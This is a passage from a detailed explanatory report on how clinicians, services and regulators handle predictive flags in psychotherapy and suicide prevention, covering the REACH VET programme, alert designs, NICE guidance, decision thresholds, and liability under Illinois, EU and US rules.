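The policy has harmed 12 patients, and the software's balanced accuracy appears to have risen from 67% to 79%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the flags were excellent and that ending treatment was right. If the developer then retrained the software on these records, it would predict even more strongly that such patients will do badly.

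This is the reverse of the insomnia trial, where successful support made the flags look less accurate than they were. Accuracy measured after people start acting on flags is therefore weak evidence of whether the flags help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model whose predicted risks match outcomes equally well before and after its introduction has not been useful for treatment decisions. If half of a service's flagged patients failed before therapists saw the flags, and half of similar patients still do, acting on the flags has probably achieved nothing.

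The way a service records outcomes can make the problem worse. Some services and researchers use a patient's last available score as the final outcome. A patient whose treatment ends on the day of a flag will then have a poor outcome on record, even if they recover a month later.

None of the psychotherapy trials has shown a harmful self-fulfilling prediction, but one is mathematically possible, and the conditions for it exist wherever a service responds to flags by reducing or ending treatment. To check for it, a service should compare the outcomes of flagged patients with those of similar patients from before the flags were introduced or, preferably, with those of a randomised comparison group.

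### Telling the patient

The evidence on whether patients benefit from seeing feedback is mixed. Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano report that, in Lambert's combined analysis, patients did no better when both they and their therapists received feedback than when only the therapists did. In a randomised trial cited by Barkham and colleagues, monitoring did not improve shared decision-making overall, but patients with mood disorders had better outcomes. The main reasons to tell a patient about a flag are that doing so is honest and that the patient may be able to explain the flag.

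Patients generally accept monitoring if they know what it is for. Barkham and colleagues describe interviews in which patients worried about why a service wanted their answers and whether it cared about anything except symptoms. Patients also doubted the point of filling in questionnaires that the therapist never mentioned. McAleavey and colleagues add that filling in a questionnaire can itself make people reflect on how they are doing, or make them suspicious of how others will use their answers. Monitoring can therefore affect patients even when the therapist says nothing about the scores.

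The best time to explain the system is at the start of treatment, before there is any bad news. The therapist can say that scores often go up and down, that a warning is a reason to talk, and that it will not automatically lead to discharge. The therapist can also ask how much the patient wants to know. If they then look at the graph together regularly, as Barkham and colleagues recommend, a poor score will be less of a shock than if the therapist showed the graph only when something was wrong.

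De Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed ten patients with borderline personality disorder, nine of whom described at least one benefit of repeated assessment. One patient found the interviews very confronting and frightening at first, but also thought that practice in talking to a stranger about her feelings had helped. Another patient's therapist learned from the results that the patient had been self-injuring, which they had never discussed. Distress during such a conversation does not by itself mean that the therapist should have avoided it. But these patients had agreed to be interviewed after treatment, and people who had found monitoring harmful may have been less willing to take part.

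How to phrase a poor forecast is partly a question of accuracy. Barkham and colleagues cite research in which patients and therapists both preferred specific information, given as a probability or a predicted score, with text and pictures. This preference doesn't show that such information helps patients. But a probability is more accurate than a red light, because it accounts for the patients who recover. In a service like the English ones, a therapist could say that progress has been slower than usual, but that about half of the people in this position improve without any special change. The figure must come from similar patients in the same kind of treatment, and the therapist should say that it cannot show whether this patient will improve.

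It seems sensible to start with the scores, which the patient can compare with how they feel, and to give an honest forecast if the patient asks for one or needs it to make a decision, such as whether to change treatment.

It may sometimes be better to wait before discussing the scores with a patient. If van Oenen and colleagues are right about people in crisis, a patient who has barely slept for three days and wants immediate help may not be able to use a discussion of their progress graph. The therapist can act on the flag at once, by consulting a colleague or offering more contact, and discuss the scores when the patient is calmer. Waiting is harder to justify if the patient must first make a decision that depends on the forecast.

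It also helps if the therapist has something ready to offer before sharing bad news, such as a possible explanation, an extra appointment or a date to look at the scores again. An automatic message to the patient cannot provide these, and it could arrive when nobody is available to discuss it.

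## Acting on suicide-risk flags

When a flag predicts that a patient will stay ill, the therapist can try a change, look at the next scores and try again. A suicide-risk flag leaves little room for trial and error, because suicide is irreversible. Suicide is also much rarer than treatment failure, so a far larger share of the flags will be wrong. Some responses, such as contacting relatives or admitting the patient to hospital, can seriously harm a person who was never in danger.

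The best-documented programme that acts on suicide-risk flags is REACH VET, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Many of its flags go to mental health clinicians, who must decide how to respond, although it is not a psychotherapy system and does not use session questionnaires.

### What the clinician must do

REACH VET began in 2017. Once a month, software scans the health records of everyone who has had VA care in the past two years. It calculates a risk score from 61 variables, including earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses, medication and recent emergency visits, and flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility, more than 6,000 patients a month in total. Because the share is fixed, a facility with more patients gets more flags, even if fewer of its patients are in danger.

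*Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a slide presentation by the VA researcher McCarthy, lists the steps that follow a flag. A coordinator at the facility sees the flagged patients on a dashboard, identifies the clinician best placed to help each one, and informs that clinician. The clinician re-evaluates the patient's care, considers how to improve it, contacts the patient, and records all this in the health record. VA policy allows two weeks for the contact.

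The clinician has to review the patient's care and try to reach the patient, but can choose what to offer. The options include more frequent contact, help with coping, and a safety plan, which is a short written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. These rules resemble the more flexible reading of the Stockholm manual, which requires a call but makes changes optional.

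Unlike the Stockholm patients, veterans usually hear about the flag. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk of suicide* (2025), VA's suicide prevention director, Matthew Miller, says the conversation has no script, but the clinician tells the veteran about the elevated risk, offers resources and asks what would help. Coordinators told the same reporter that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

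### What changed for flagged veterans

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared 40,816 patients flagged in the programme's first two years with 36,604 whom the software would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Many people flagged at a bad moment improve anyway, so the study compared how much each group changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it. To allow for other changes in VA care, it also subtracted the corresponding difference among patients just below the cut-off.

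| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 31 more per 100 patients |
| Share of appointments missed | 1 percentage point lower |
| New safety plan, if the patient had none in the past two years | 8 percentage points higher |
| Psychiatric admissions | 8 fewer per 100 patients |
| Days with an emergency visit | 3 fewer per 100 patients |
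| Patients with a documented suicide attempt | 5 percentage points lower |
| Outpatient mental health visits | No significant change |
| Deaths by suicide | No significant change |
| Deaths from any cause | No significant change |

The size of the fall in suicide attempts is uncertain. The estimated fall was 2 percentage points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and 5 points after. The groups differed little in age or sex, so it is odd that the adjustment changed the estimate so much, and the smaller figure seems safer. The groups' trends before the flag also differed slightly for every outcome except those concerning appointments, even after the researchers' corrections.

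Other features of the study could have hidden some of the benefit. Clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient may record suicide attempts they would otherwise have missed. Many flagged patients also never got the outreach. Clinicians reached about 32% of them in March 2017 and about 61% in December 2018. According to McCarthy's slides, by September 2021 clinicians were trying to contact 99% of flagged patients and reaching 89% of those they tried.

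The increase in safety plans was also modest in absolute terms. Among flagged patients without a recent plan, 17% got a new one within six months, compared with 13% before the programme.

Within six months of a flag, 84 of 30,288 patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier group. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) added patients flagged up to mid-2021, followed deaths for up to two years, and again found no significant effect on suicide. The two-year result is compatible with anywhere from about a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. The researchers calculated that a study would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

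The programme may also prevent attempts without preventing deaths, because people who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt and may benefit less from outreach. Dent and colleagues note that those who die tend to be older, are more often men, and use more lethal methods.

The researchers in both studies mostly worked for VA, and McCarthy had helped develop the original model, but they plainly reported that they found no effect on deaths. Their comparisons are better evidence than the stories managers hear. Former VA secretary David Shulkin told Government Executive about veterans who asked how the caller had known this was the worst time of their lives. With thousands of calls a month to people with severe problems, some will come at such a time by chance.

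### Most flags are wrong

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018 and counted outcomes over the next 30 days. The table shows the paper's monthly averages, with the remaining cells calculated by subtraction.

| | Attempted or died by suicide | Did neither | Total |
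|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 325 | 5,951 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 1,911 | 6,268,922 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 2,236 | 6,274,873 | 6,277,109 |

Of the 6,276 flags, 325 were correct, a positive predictive value of 5.2%. About 95 of every 100 flagged patients neither attempted suicide nor died by it that month, even though the model wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand of the patients who did neither.

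For deaths alone, the share is far lower. An average of 3.4 flagged patients died by suicide each month, or about one in 1,850. Unflagged patients accounted for 98% of the 179 monthly suicides. Even if the 6,276 flagged patients had included all 179 who died, 97% of the flags would still have been wrong.

Counting attempts over a longer period makes the flags look more accurate, because more of the flagged patients will have made an attempt. The programme was also running in 2018, so outreach may have prevented some attempts and made correct flags look like false alarms, as in the insomnia trial. Harris and colleagues think this effect was small.

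The flag still marks a large difference in risk. A flagged patient had about a one in 19 chance of attempting or dying by suicide within 30 days, compared with about one in 3,300 for an unflagged patient. It would be a mistake for a clinician to ignore the flag because it is usually wrong, or to treat the patient as somebody about to attempt suicide.

### Criticism and a new model

In 2024, the Fuller Project, a news organisation, reported that the model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women. Most VA patients are men, so a model can predict well on average and still miss many women. VA has since introduced REACH VET 2.0 (in June 2025, according to McCarthy's slides), which takes account of military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence.

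The new model uses 650 predictors and the records of more than 7 million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk*. The laboratory claims that the model identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. All the evaluations described above tested the original model, so their figures may not apply to the new one.

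Another criticism is that VA is screening the wrong group of patients. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped refine the original model, told Government Executive that a different model, applied to recently hospitalised patients, would find three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same effort. Kessler is working on that research, so the claim needs an independent test. But it makes sense to focus on recently hospitalised patients, because suicide is less rare among them.

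The programme still has political support. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that a funding law for 2026 encourages VA to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide, and that REACH VET has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017. REACH VET is still listed in the AI inventory that VA released in January 2026. According to Smith (2026) in *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory*, VA maintains that AI tools only provide support and that its staff remain responsible for clinical decisions.

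### Interruptive and passive alerts

REACH VET relies on a coordinator to make sure a clinician notices the flag. Software can also show the flag during an appointment, either in a window that interrupts the clinician or as a note that the clinician may overlook. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared these two displays at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics in Tennessee. The clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some neurological disorders raise the risk.

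When a patient checked in, a model used the patient's diagnoses, medication, earlier visits and demographic details to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the probability was 2% or more, as it was at 596 of 7,732 appointments (8%), the software randomly chose one of two alerts. The interruptive alert opened a window on the clinician's screen. The passive alert showed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient's summary panel, and the clinician had to move the cursor over them to see the same window.

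| | Interruptive alert (289 appointments) | Passive alert (307 appointments) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians were about ten times as likely to choose an assessment after an interruptive alert as after a non-interruptive one. (The 18-fold difference that Walsh and colleagues mention is an odds ratio.) But for 58 of the 121 patients they chose to assess, the notes contained no assessment. Some clinicians may have assessed the patient without recording it, and others may have clicked the option just to close the alert.

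In the same clinics a year earlier, 8% of comparable appointments had a documented assessment, so the passive alert did no better than no alert. A service that installs a passive alert should not assume that anybody has seen it.

The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevents suicide attempts, which are rare. Neither group's records contained any suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in the following 30 days.

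The absence of attempts also raises doubts about the model. It gave the 561 flagged patients an average risk of a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 of them attempting suicide within 30 days. Other hospitals may have treated some attempts that never reached Vanderbilt's records, but such a large gap suggests the model overestimated the risk in these clinics. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) had already found that the model's performance varied between settings, and advised recalibrating it before use in a new one.

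Clinicians who see too many interruptive alerts begin to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. Walsh and colleagues point out that their model limited interruptions to 8% of appointments. But if nearly every interruption is unnecessary, clinicians may stop taking even a small number seriously, and a six-month trial is rather short for detecting that. A psychotherapy service could reserve interruptive alerts for suicide risk and show ordinary "not on track" flags beside the score, which the therapist should be looking at anyway.

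The results may not transfer to therapists, who are more used to asking about suicide than neurologists are. A trial in the behavioural health services of three large American health systems should be more relevant. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes their usual procedure. The patient fills in the PHQ-9, which includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. If the answer suggests a risk, the clinician does a full assessment. If that confirms the risk, the clinician refers the patient to outpatient support, an emergency department or inpatient care, depending on urgency.

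The procedure may stop at the first step if the patient skips the PHQ-9 question or denies having such thoughts. The new trial adds a risk model, which can prompt an assessment even then. In one VA analysis, 72% of suicides were among patients who had answered no to that question, which suggests that relying on it alone could miss many patients at risk.

### England's advice against prediction

By contrast, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. Instead, NICE tells them to assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe, both immediately and in the longer term. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk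 assessment* still presented this as the current position in March 2026.

The advice also reached psychotherapists through a *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asked training providers and professional bodies to make sure that students and members followed it. The letter says that suicide risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5% and are therefore wrong more than 95% of the time. REACH VET's figure for attempts within 30 days is almost the same. But it is misleading to call a flag "wrong" when the people it identifies are at about 170 times the usual risk.

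NICE's stronger argument is that if a service offers help only to patients flagged as high-risk, most of those who go on to die will not get it. NHS England's guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, makes a similar point. It reports that clinicians had judged 80% of the mental health patients who died by suicide to be at low risk when they last saw them, according to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*. This figure shows why a low rating is a bad reason to withhold care. It does not prove that the judgements were worthless, because clinicians may rate most patients as low risk, and a small risk across a large group can still account for most of the deaths.

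Much of the evidence against predicting suicide concerns short clinical scales, not models that search health records. One study listed in University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* found that most scales used after self-harm did no better than the clinician's or the patient's own rating. But NICE's wording covers "tools" in general, and a programme like REACH VET would be hard to reconcile with it if the extra outreach counts as treatment. NICE does leave some room for judgement, as its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) says professionals should take the guideline fully into account, alongside each patient's needs and preferences.

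### The case for using predictions to offer more help

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low positive predictive value is not a reason to reject a model without knowing how clinicians will respond to its flags. If the response does no harm and has other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths, a service can tolerate many wrong flags. They also want models to give a probability instead of a label such as "high risk", so that clinicians and patients can choose a threshold that suits the decision. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the Vanderbilt model's apparently were not in the neurology clinics.

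An economic study of American primary care estimated how often a flag must be correct for the response to be worth its cost. The estimates assume that the model flags 5% of patients who do not go on to have the outcome it predicts.

| Response to the flag | Correct flags needed, suicide attempts | Correct flags needed, suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and telephone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
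| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

REACH VET's 30-day rate of attempts or deaths, 5.2%, is well above both thresholds for attempts. Its 30-day death rate, 0.054%, is slightly below the lower threshold for deaths, but its six-month death rate, 0.28%, is above both. Seyedsalehi and Fazel do not give the period that the thresholds cover, so the comparison is only rough. The thresholds also depend on how well the help works, and REACH VET has not been shown to prevent deaths.

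The same researchers, Seyedsalehi and Fazel, criticise NICE in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* for drawing strong conclusions from a review that included very little evidence. Fazel helped to develop several risk calculators, including one for suicide after self-harm, and declares this as a competing interest. Both accept that a model is useful only if it leads to effective help, and that randomised trials should test whether it does.

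The two sides disagree less than they seem to. NICE objects most clearly to using a prediction to refuse treatment or discharge somebody, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel's strongest argument is for using one to offer extra care. They still disagree about whether a service can do this without starting to use predictions to withhold care. Clinicians with full caseloads may come to treat unflagged patients as safe, even if this is against the rules. A service that uses flags should therefore keep asking every patient about suicide, and count how many patients who attempt it had not been flagged.

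### Choosing a response to a flag that is usually wrong

Clinicians can use the threshold formula from the insomnia research to help judge which responses to a flag are worthwhile. If 5.2% of flags are correct, a response is worthwhile when its benefit to a patient who would otherwise attempt suicide is at least 18 times its harm to a patient who would not.

A conversation can easily meet that standard. The therapist asks directly about suicidal thoughts, plans and access to means, and about any recent changes. If the flag is wrong, the conversation has taken a few minutes and may have caused some discomfort. Writing a safety plan together, phoning between sessions or bringing the next appointment forward also does little harm. Flagged patients often have serious problems, such as severe depression or an earlier attempt, so they may benefit from the extra attention even if they would not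 have attempted suicide that month.

Hospital admission is unlikely to meet the standard on the basis of a flag alone. If VA had admitted everyone the model flagged in an average month of 2018, it would have admitted 5,951 people who did not attempt suicide in the next 30 days. Some would have lost work or housing, or learned not to be honest with clinicians. Calling the police or telling relatives against the patient's wishes can also damage trust.

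To take such steps, a clinician needs grounds from the clinical assessment, for example that the patient intends to act, has a plan and the means to carry it out, or cannot say how they will stay safe until the next contact. The patient's circumstances also matter. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a clinician might reasonably set a higher threshold for referral or admission if the patient has strong social support, for example. The law may also require or restrict some of these steps, as the next section explains.

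The hardest case is a flagged patient who says nothing is wrong. VA's figures on negative PHQ-9 answers show that a denial is not enough to dismiss the flag, but the flag is not evidence that the patient is lying. The therapist can explain why they are asking, offer a safety plan anyway, arrange to speak again within days instead of weeks, and ask a colleague or supervisor to review the decision. If the patient still denies any danger at the next contact and nothing else points to it, the therapist can continue treatment as planned and note what they asked and why they decided not to do more.

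## Who answers for the decision under Illinois's therapy law and other rules

A licensing board or a court may ask a therapist to explain what they did about a flag. Few laws deal with such flags directly. An Illinois law comes closest because it limits how therapists may use AI. The European Union's AI Act and American device rules mainly bind the companies that make the software and the clinics that use it. A patient who wanted compensation would usually have to sue for malpractice.

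### What therapists in Illinois may use AI for

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy in the state, partly to stop companies from offering therapy by AI. It also restricts how those professionals use AI.

| Use of AI | Rule for the licensed professional |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, messages about practical arrangements | Allowed |
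| Keeping records and therapy notes, finding outside services | Allowed |
| Analysing anonymized data to track clients' progress | Allowed, if the professional reviews the results |
| Support that involves recording or transcribing a session | Allowed with written notice and the client's consent |
| Recommending treatments or drafting treatment plans | Allowed only if the professional reviews and approves them |
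| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Forbidden |
| Therapeutic communication with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The professional keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" in every permitted use. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act gives patients no express right to sue.

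The definition of a licensed professional in Illinois's therapy law excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist who received the same flag as a psychologist would apparently not have to follow the law's limits.

Illinois's therapy law allows software to draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Some descriptions of the law are stricter than its text. A press release, Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), said therapists could not use AI to make any patient decisions or treatment plans. A clinic that relied on the press release might switch off tools that the law allows.

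### How the Act applies to a flag

Suppose software predicts from questionnaire scores that a client will deteriorate, and shows the flag only to the therapist. The therapist makes the therapeutic decisions and the software never communicates with the client, so the flag is probably lawful, but two parts of the Act leave some doubt.

One difficulty is the word "anonymized" in the Act's list of permitted support, because a flag is useless unless the therapist knows which client it concerns. A clinic could send the scores to the software under a code number and match the result to the client afterwards, but privacy lawyers do not usually call data anonymous if someone can still identify the person. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, so tracking an identified client may well be lawful too, though a cautious lawyer could reply that the legislature must have chosen that word for a reason.

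The Act's ban on detecting emotions or mental states is the other source of doubt. A client who rates their own hopelessness on a questionnaire has already reported a mental state, so software that adds up the ratings arguably detects nothing. Software that infers distress from a client's face, voice or wording, like the models that Hallmen, Faust and their colleagues tested, comes much closer to what the Act forbids. The client's consent to a recording would not change that. Suicide-risk models are harder to classify because they predict behavior, but clinicians may treat the score as a measure of suicidal thinking.

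If the software also suggests a different treatment, the therapist must review and approve the suggestion, though the Act does not define "review". A therapist who approved every suggestion unread might comply with the Act's wording, but the software would in effect be making the decisions. The same would be true at a clinic that automatically discharged or transferred clients after a red flag. A compulsory telephone call, as in the Stockholm manual, seems safer because it leaves the treatment decision to the therapist.

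Sending the client an automatic message about the flag would be risky, because therapeutic communication under the Act includes written interactions intended to address a person's mental health. The therapist should therefore tell the client personally.

A therapist who wants to warn a relative about a suicide-risk flag has to consult the state's mental health confidentiality act. The 2025 Act keeps clients' records and communications confidential except where that law requires disclosure, and it creates no new exception for AI warnings.

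Nevada and Utah also passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. Nevada limits therapists mainly to administrative uses of AI, while Utah's law covers mental health chatbots. A service that treats clients in several states therefore cannot assume that a flag permitted in Illinois is permitted in the others.

### Whether a flag is "high-risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A tool that flags patients could fall into that class through medical-device law or a list of sensitive uses.

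Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess it. EU device rules generally require an outside assessment for software that informs treatment decisions, so a flag that a company sells for this purpose would probably be high-risk.

An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 narrowed the term "safety component". *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, explains that software that only assists users no longer automatically counts as a safety component, provided that a malfunction would not endanger anyone. The change would not help the maker of a flag that is itself a medical device.

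The list of sensitive uses includes access to essential public services. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department. A progress flag in ordinary therapy does not control access to care, but a public service that used the forecast to decide who could start or continue treatment might be covered.

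The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the draft guidelines, human intervention does not by itself take a listed system out of the high-risk class, so a developer cannot avoid that class just by leaving the final decision to a therapist. The draft is less helpful for medical devices because, as RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports, it does not name types of device.

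### What the AI Act asks of developers and clinics

According to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are running, not only afterwards. The overseers must also be able to disregard or override a system's output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of "deployers", which in this case means the clinic. It must:

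- use the system according to the developer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The requirement that overseers have authority matters in a clinic like Sentio, where most therapists were students. A trainee who is not allowed to depart from the software's advice cannot usefully oversee it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

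Article 26 also requires clinics to tell people when a high-risk system on the list of sensitive uses helps to make decisions about them. It does not require clinics to tell patients about a flag that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, though data protection law may.

None of these duties applies yet. The amendment moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, clinics that use any AI system must take steps to help their staff understand it. Before the amendment, they had to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently. The AI Act could affect the clinics in Stockholm and Trier within two years, but England's services are outside the EU.

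### Risk scores and reviewable advice in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

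1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA counts psychologists and clinical social workers as health professionals. Software that gives advice to patients is not exempt, so an automatic warning to the patient would raise a problem under FDA rules as well as Illinois law.

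A flag based on questionnaires probably meets the first two conditions. Software that analyses recordings of sessions may not meet the first, because the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device.

Under the third condition, FDA distinguishes between risk scores partly by how soon the predicted event may happen. It does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. By analogy, FDA probably won't regulate a flag that treatment will probably fail in two months, but it probably will regulate a warning that a patient may attempt suicide tonight.

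Predictions of suicide attempts within 30 days, like Vanderbilt's, are somewhere between these, and none of FDA's examples concerns suicide. The display could also matter, because an alert that interrupts an appointment seems to require an immediate decision, while a monthly list gives the clinician time to think. FDA considers urgency because people under time pressure are more likely to rely too heavily on automated advice.

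Many flags could fail the fourth condition. FDA's closest example is software that ranks treatments for depression using results from a database of clinical studies. FDA would regulate it because the clinician cannot read the full studies or see which best match the patient.

A flag showing only a red dot would be at least as hard to review. Trier's display of similar former patients is more informative, but the FDA also recommends describing how the developers tested the software and showing whether any of the patient's data are missing. A complex model such as a random forest can still qualify even if the therapist can't retrace every step, as long as a plain-language description explains the method, the data behind it and how well it performed.

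An exemption means that the maker does not have to ask FDA to review the software, so it does not show that FDA has examined the software and found it accurate. A therapist or clinic that uses an exempt flag has to find out for itself how often the flag is right.

### Following or overriding a flag in a malpractice case

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the therapist did not act as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this caused harm. Legal scholars generally expect courts to apply the same test when software has advised the clinician. Under that test, a therapist can be liable even after following a flag, and is not liable merely because the flag turned out to be right. There are few, if any, court decisions about progress flags in psychotherapy, so the table applies general malpractice principles.

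| | The flag proved right | The flag proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The therapist followed it** | Low risk, unless the therapist carried out the response carelessly | Low risk after a conversation or extra support, higher after a drastic step that rested on the flag alone |
| **The therapist overrode it** | Highest risk, because the records show a warning before the harm | Low risk, because the patient did well |

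A therapist who followed a wrong flag could point to the software, but this would not be a complete defence. If a careful colleague would have questioned a suggestion to end treatment or admit the patient to hospital, the therapist should have questioned it too.

A therapist who overrode a flag that came true is in the weakest position, but the outcome doesn't prove that the override was unreasonable. If 28% of a service's flags come true, as in the invented example at the start, therapists who override flags for good reasons will sometimes see the patient deteriorate. A court should judge the reason by what the therapist knew at the time, which is difficult once everybody knows how the treatment ended.

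Even if the therapist was careless to override the flag, the patient still has to show that acting on it would have helped. American courts usually require this to be more likely than not. In the Stockholm insomnia trial, treatment failed for 64% of flagged patients without extra support and 37% with it. If the support made nobody worse, it would have prevented about 42% of the failures in the unsupported group. For an average patient whose treatment failed without support, then, the treatment was slightly more likely than not to have failed anyway. A patient might have a stronger case in states that accept claims for a lost chance of a good outcome, or with evidence about the specific obstacle the therapist overlooked.

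What counts as careful practice can also change. If most services start using flags and discussing them with patients, a therapist who never looks at them will be harder to defend.

### The mock jurors who judged radiologists

Researchers have tested how ordinary people judge clinicians who disagree with AI, but in radiology rather than psychotherapy. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and in the other, a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had also analyzed the scan, what it had found, and whether participants were told about its error rate.

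| Brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew how often its "normal" results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and says participants sympathized more with a radiologist who contradicted the AI once they knew it made errors.

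Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the same team then tested, with nearly 300 mock jurors, whether it matters when the radiologist uses the AI. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with its result. Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist who read the scan twice, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A therapist could do something similar by noting how the patient seems to be doing before looking at the flag.

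The results may not carry over to psychotherapy. The radiologist's job was to see a bleed that was already on the scan, whereas a progress flag is a forecast of something that may never happen. The therapist may also have learned something from the patient that was not in the software's data, which is a better reason to disagree than having overlooked a bleed. Both differences should make jurors more lenient towards therapists.

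However, jurors might be harsher after a suicide, because an earlier flag would look like a clear warning in hindsight. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that the follow-up study cannot predict the outcome of real cases. In both original lawsuits, the radiologist had missed a real abnormality, so the experiment provides no evidence on how jurors would judge a clinician who followed or overrode a false alarm.

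The effect of error rates may be the most useful finding for clinics. If most of a service's flags are false alarms, a therapist accused of ignoring a flag would want the jury to know that, but the service can supply the rate only if it has tracked how many of its flags were wrong.

### Whether oversight puts the blame on the wrong person

A common objection to oversight duties is that they blame someone who could not have prevented the error. The therapist usually did not choose the software and cannot inspect the model. If an update made the software miss more of the patients who are getting worse, a therapist with 20 patients would have almost no chance of noticing, but in Illinois would still have "full responsibility" for the outputs. The vendor and the clinic could point to the therapist as proof that a human was in control.

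Defenders of these duties reply that therapists can take responsibility for the treatment without understanding the model, because they can check the questionnaire, talk to the patient and ask a supervisor. Therapists would also have less reason to do these things if they were not responsible.

Professional bodies also hold the clinician responsible. *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, from the association of North American psychology licensing boards (ASPPB), states that AI "cannot assume professional responsibility". It quotes a Canadian psychologist who compares AI to a junior staff member whose work the psychologist must check. The Australian Psychological Society holds psychologists fully responsible for their software's outputs, though its article quotes a psychologist who worries that suggested next steps can "blur accountability".

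The comparison with a junior colleague is imperfect because many flags show the therapist only a colour. A supervisor can ask a junior why they are worried about a patient, and can learn which of their worries to trust.

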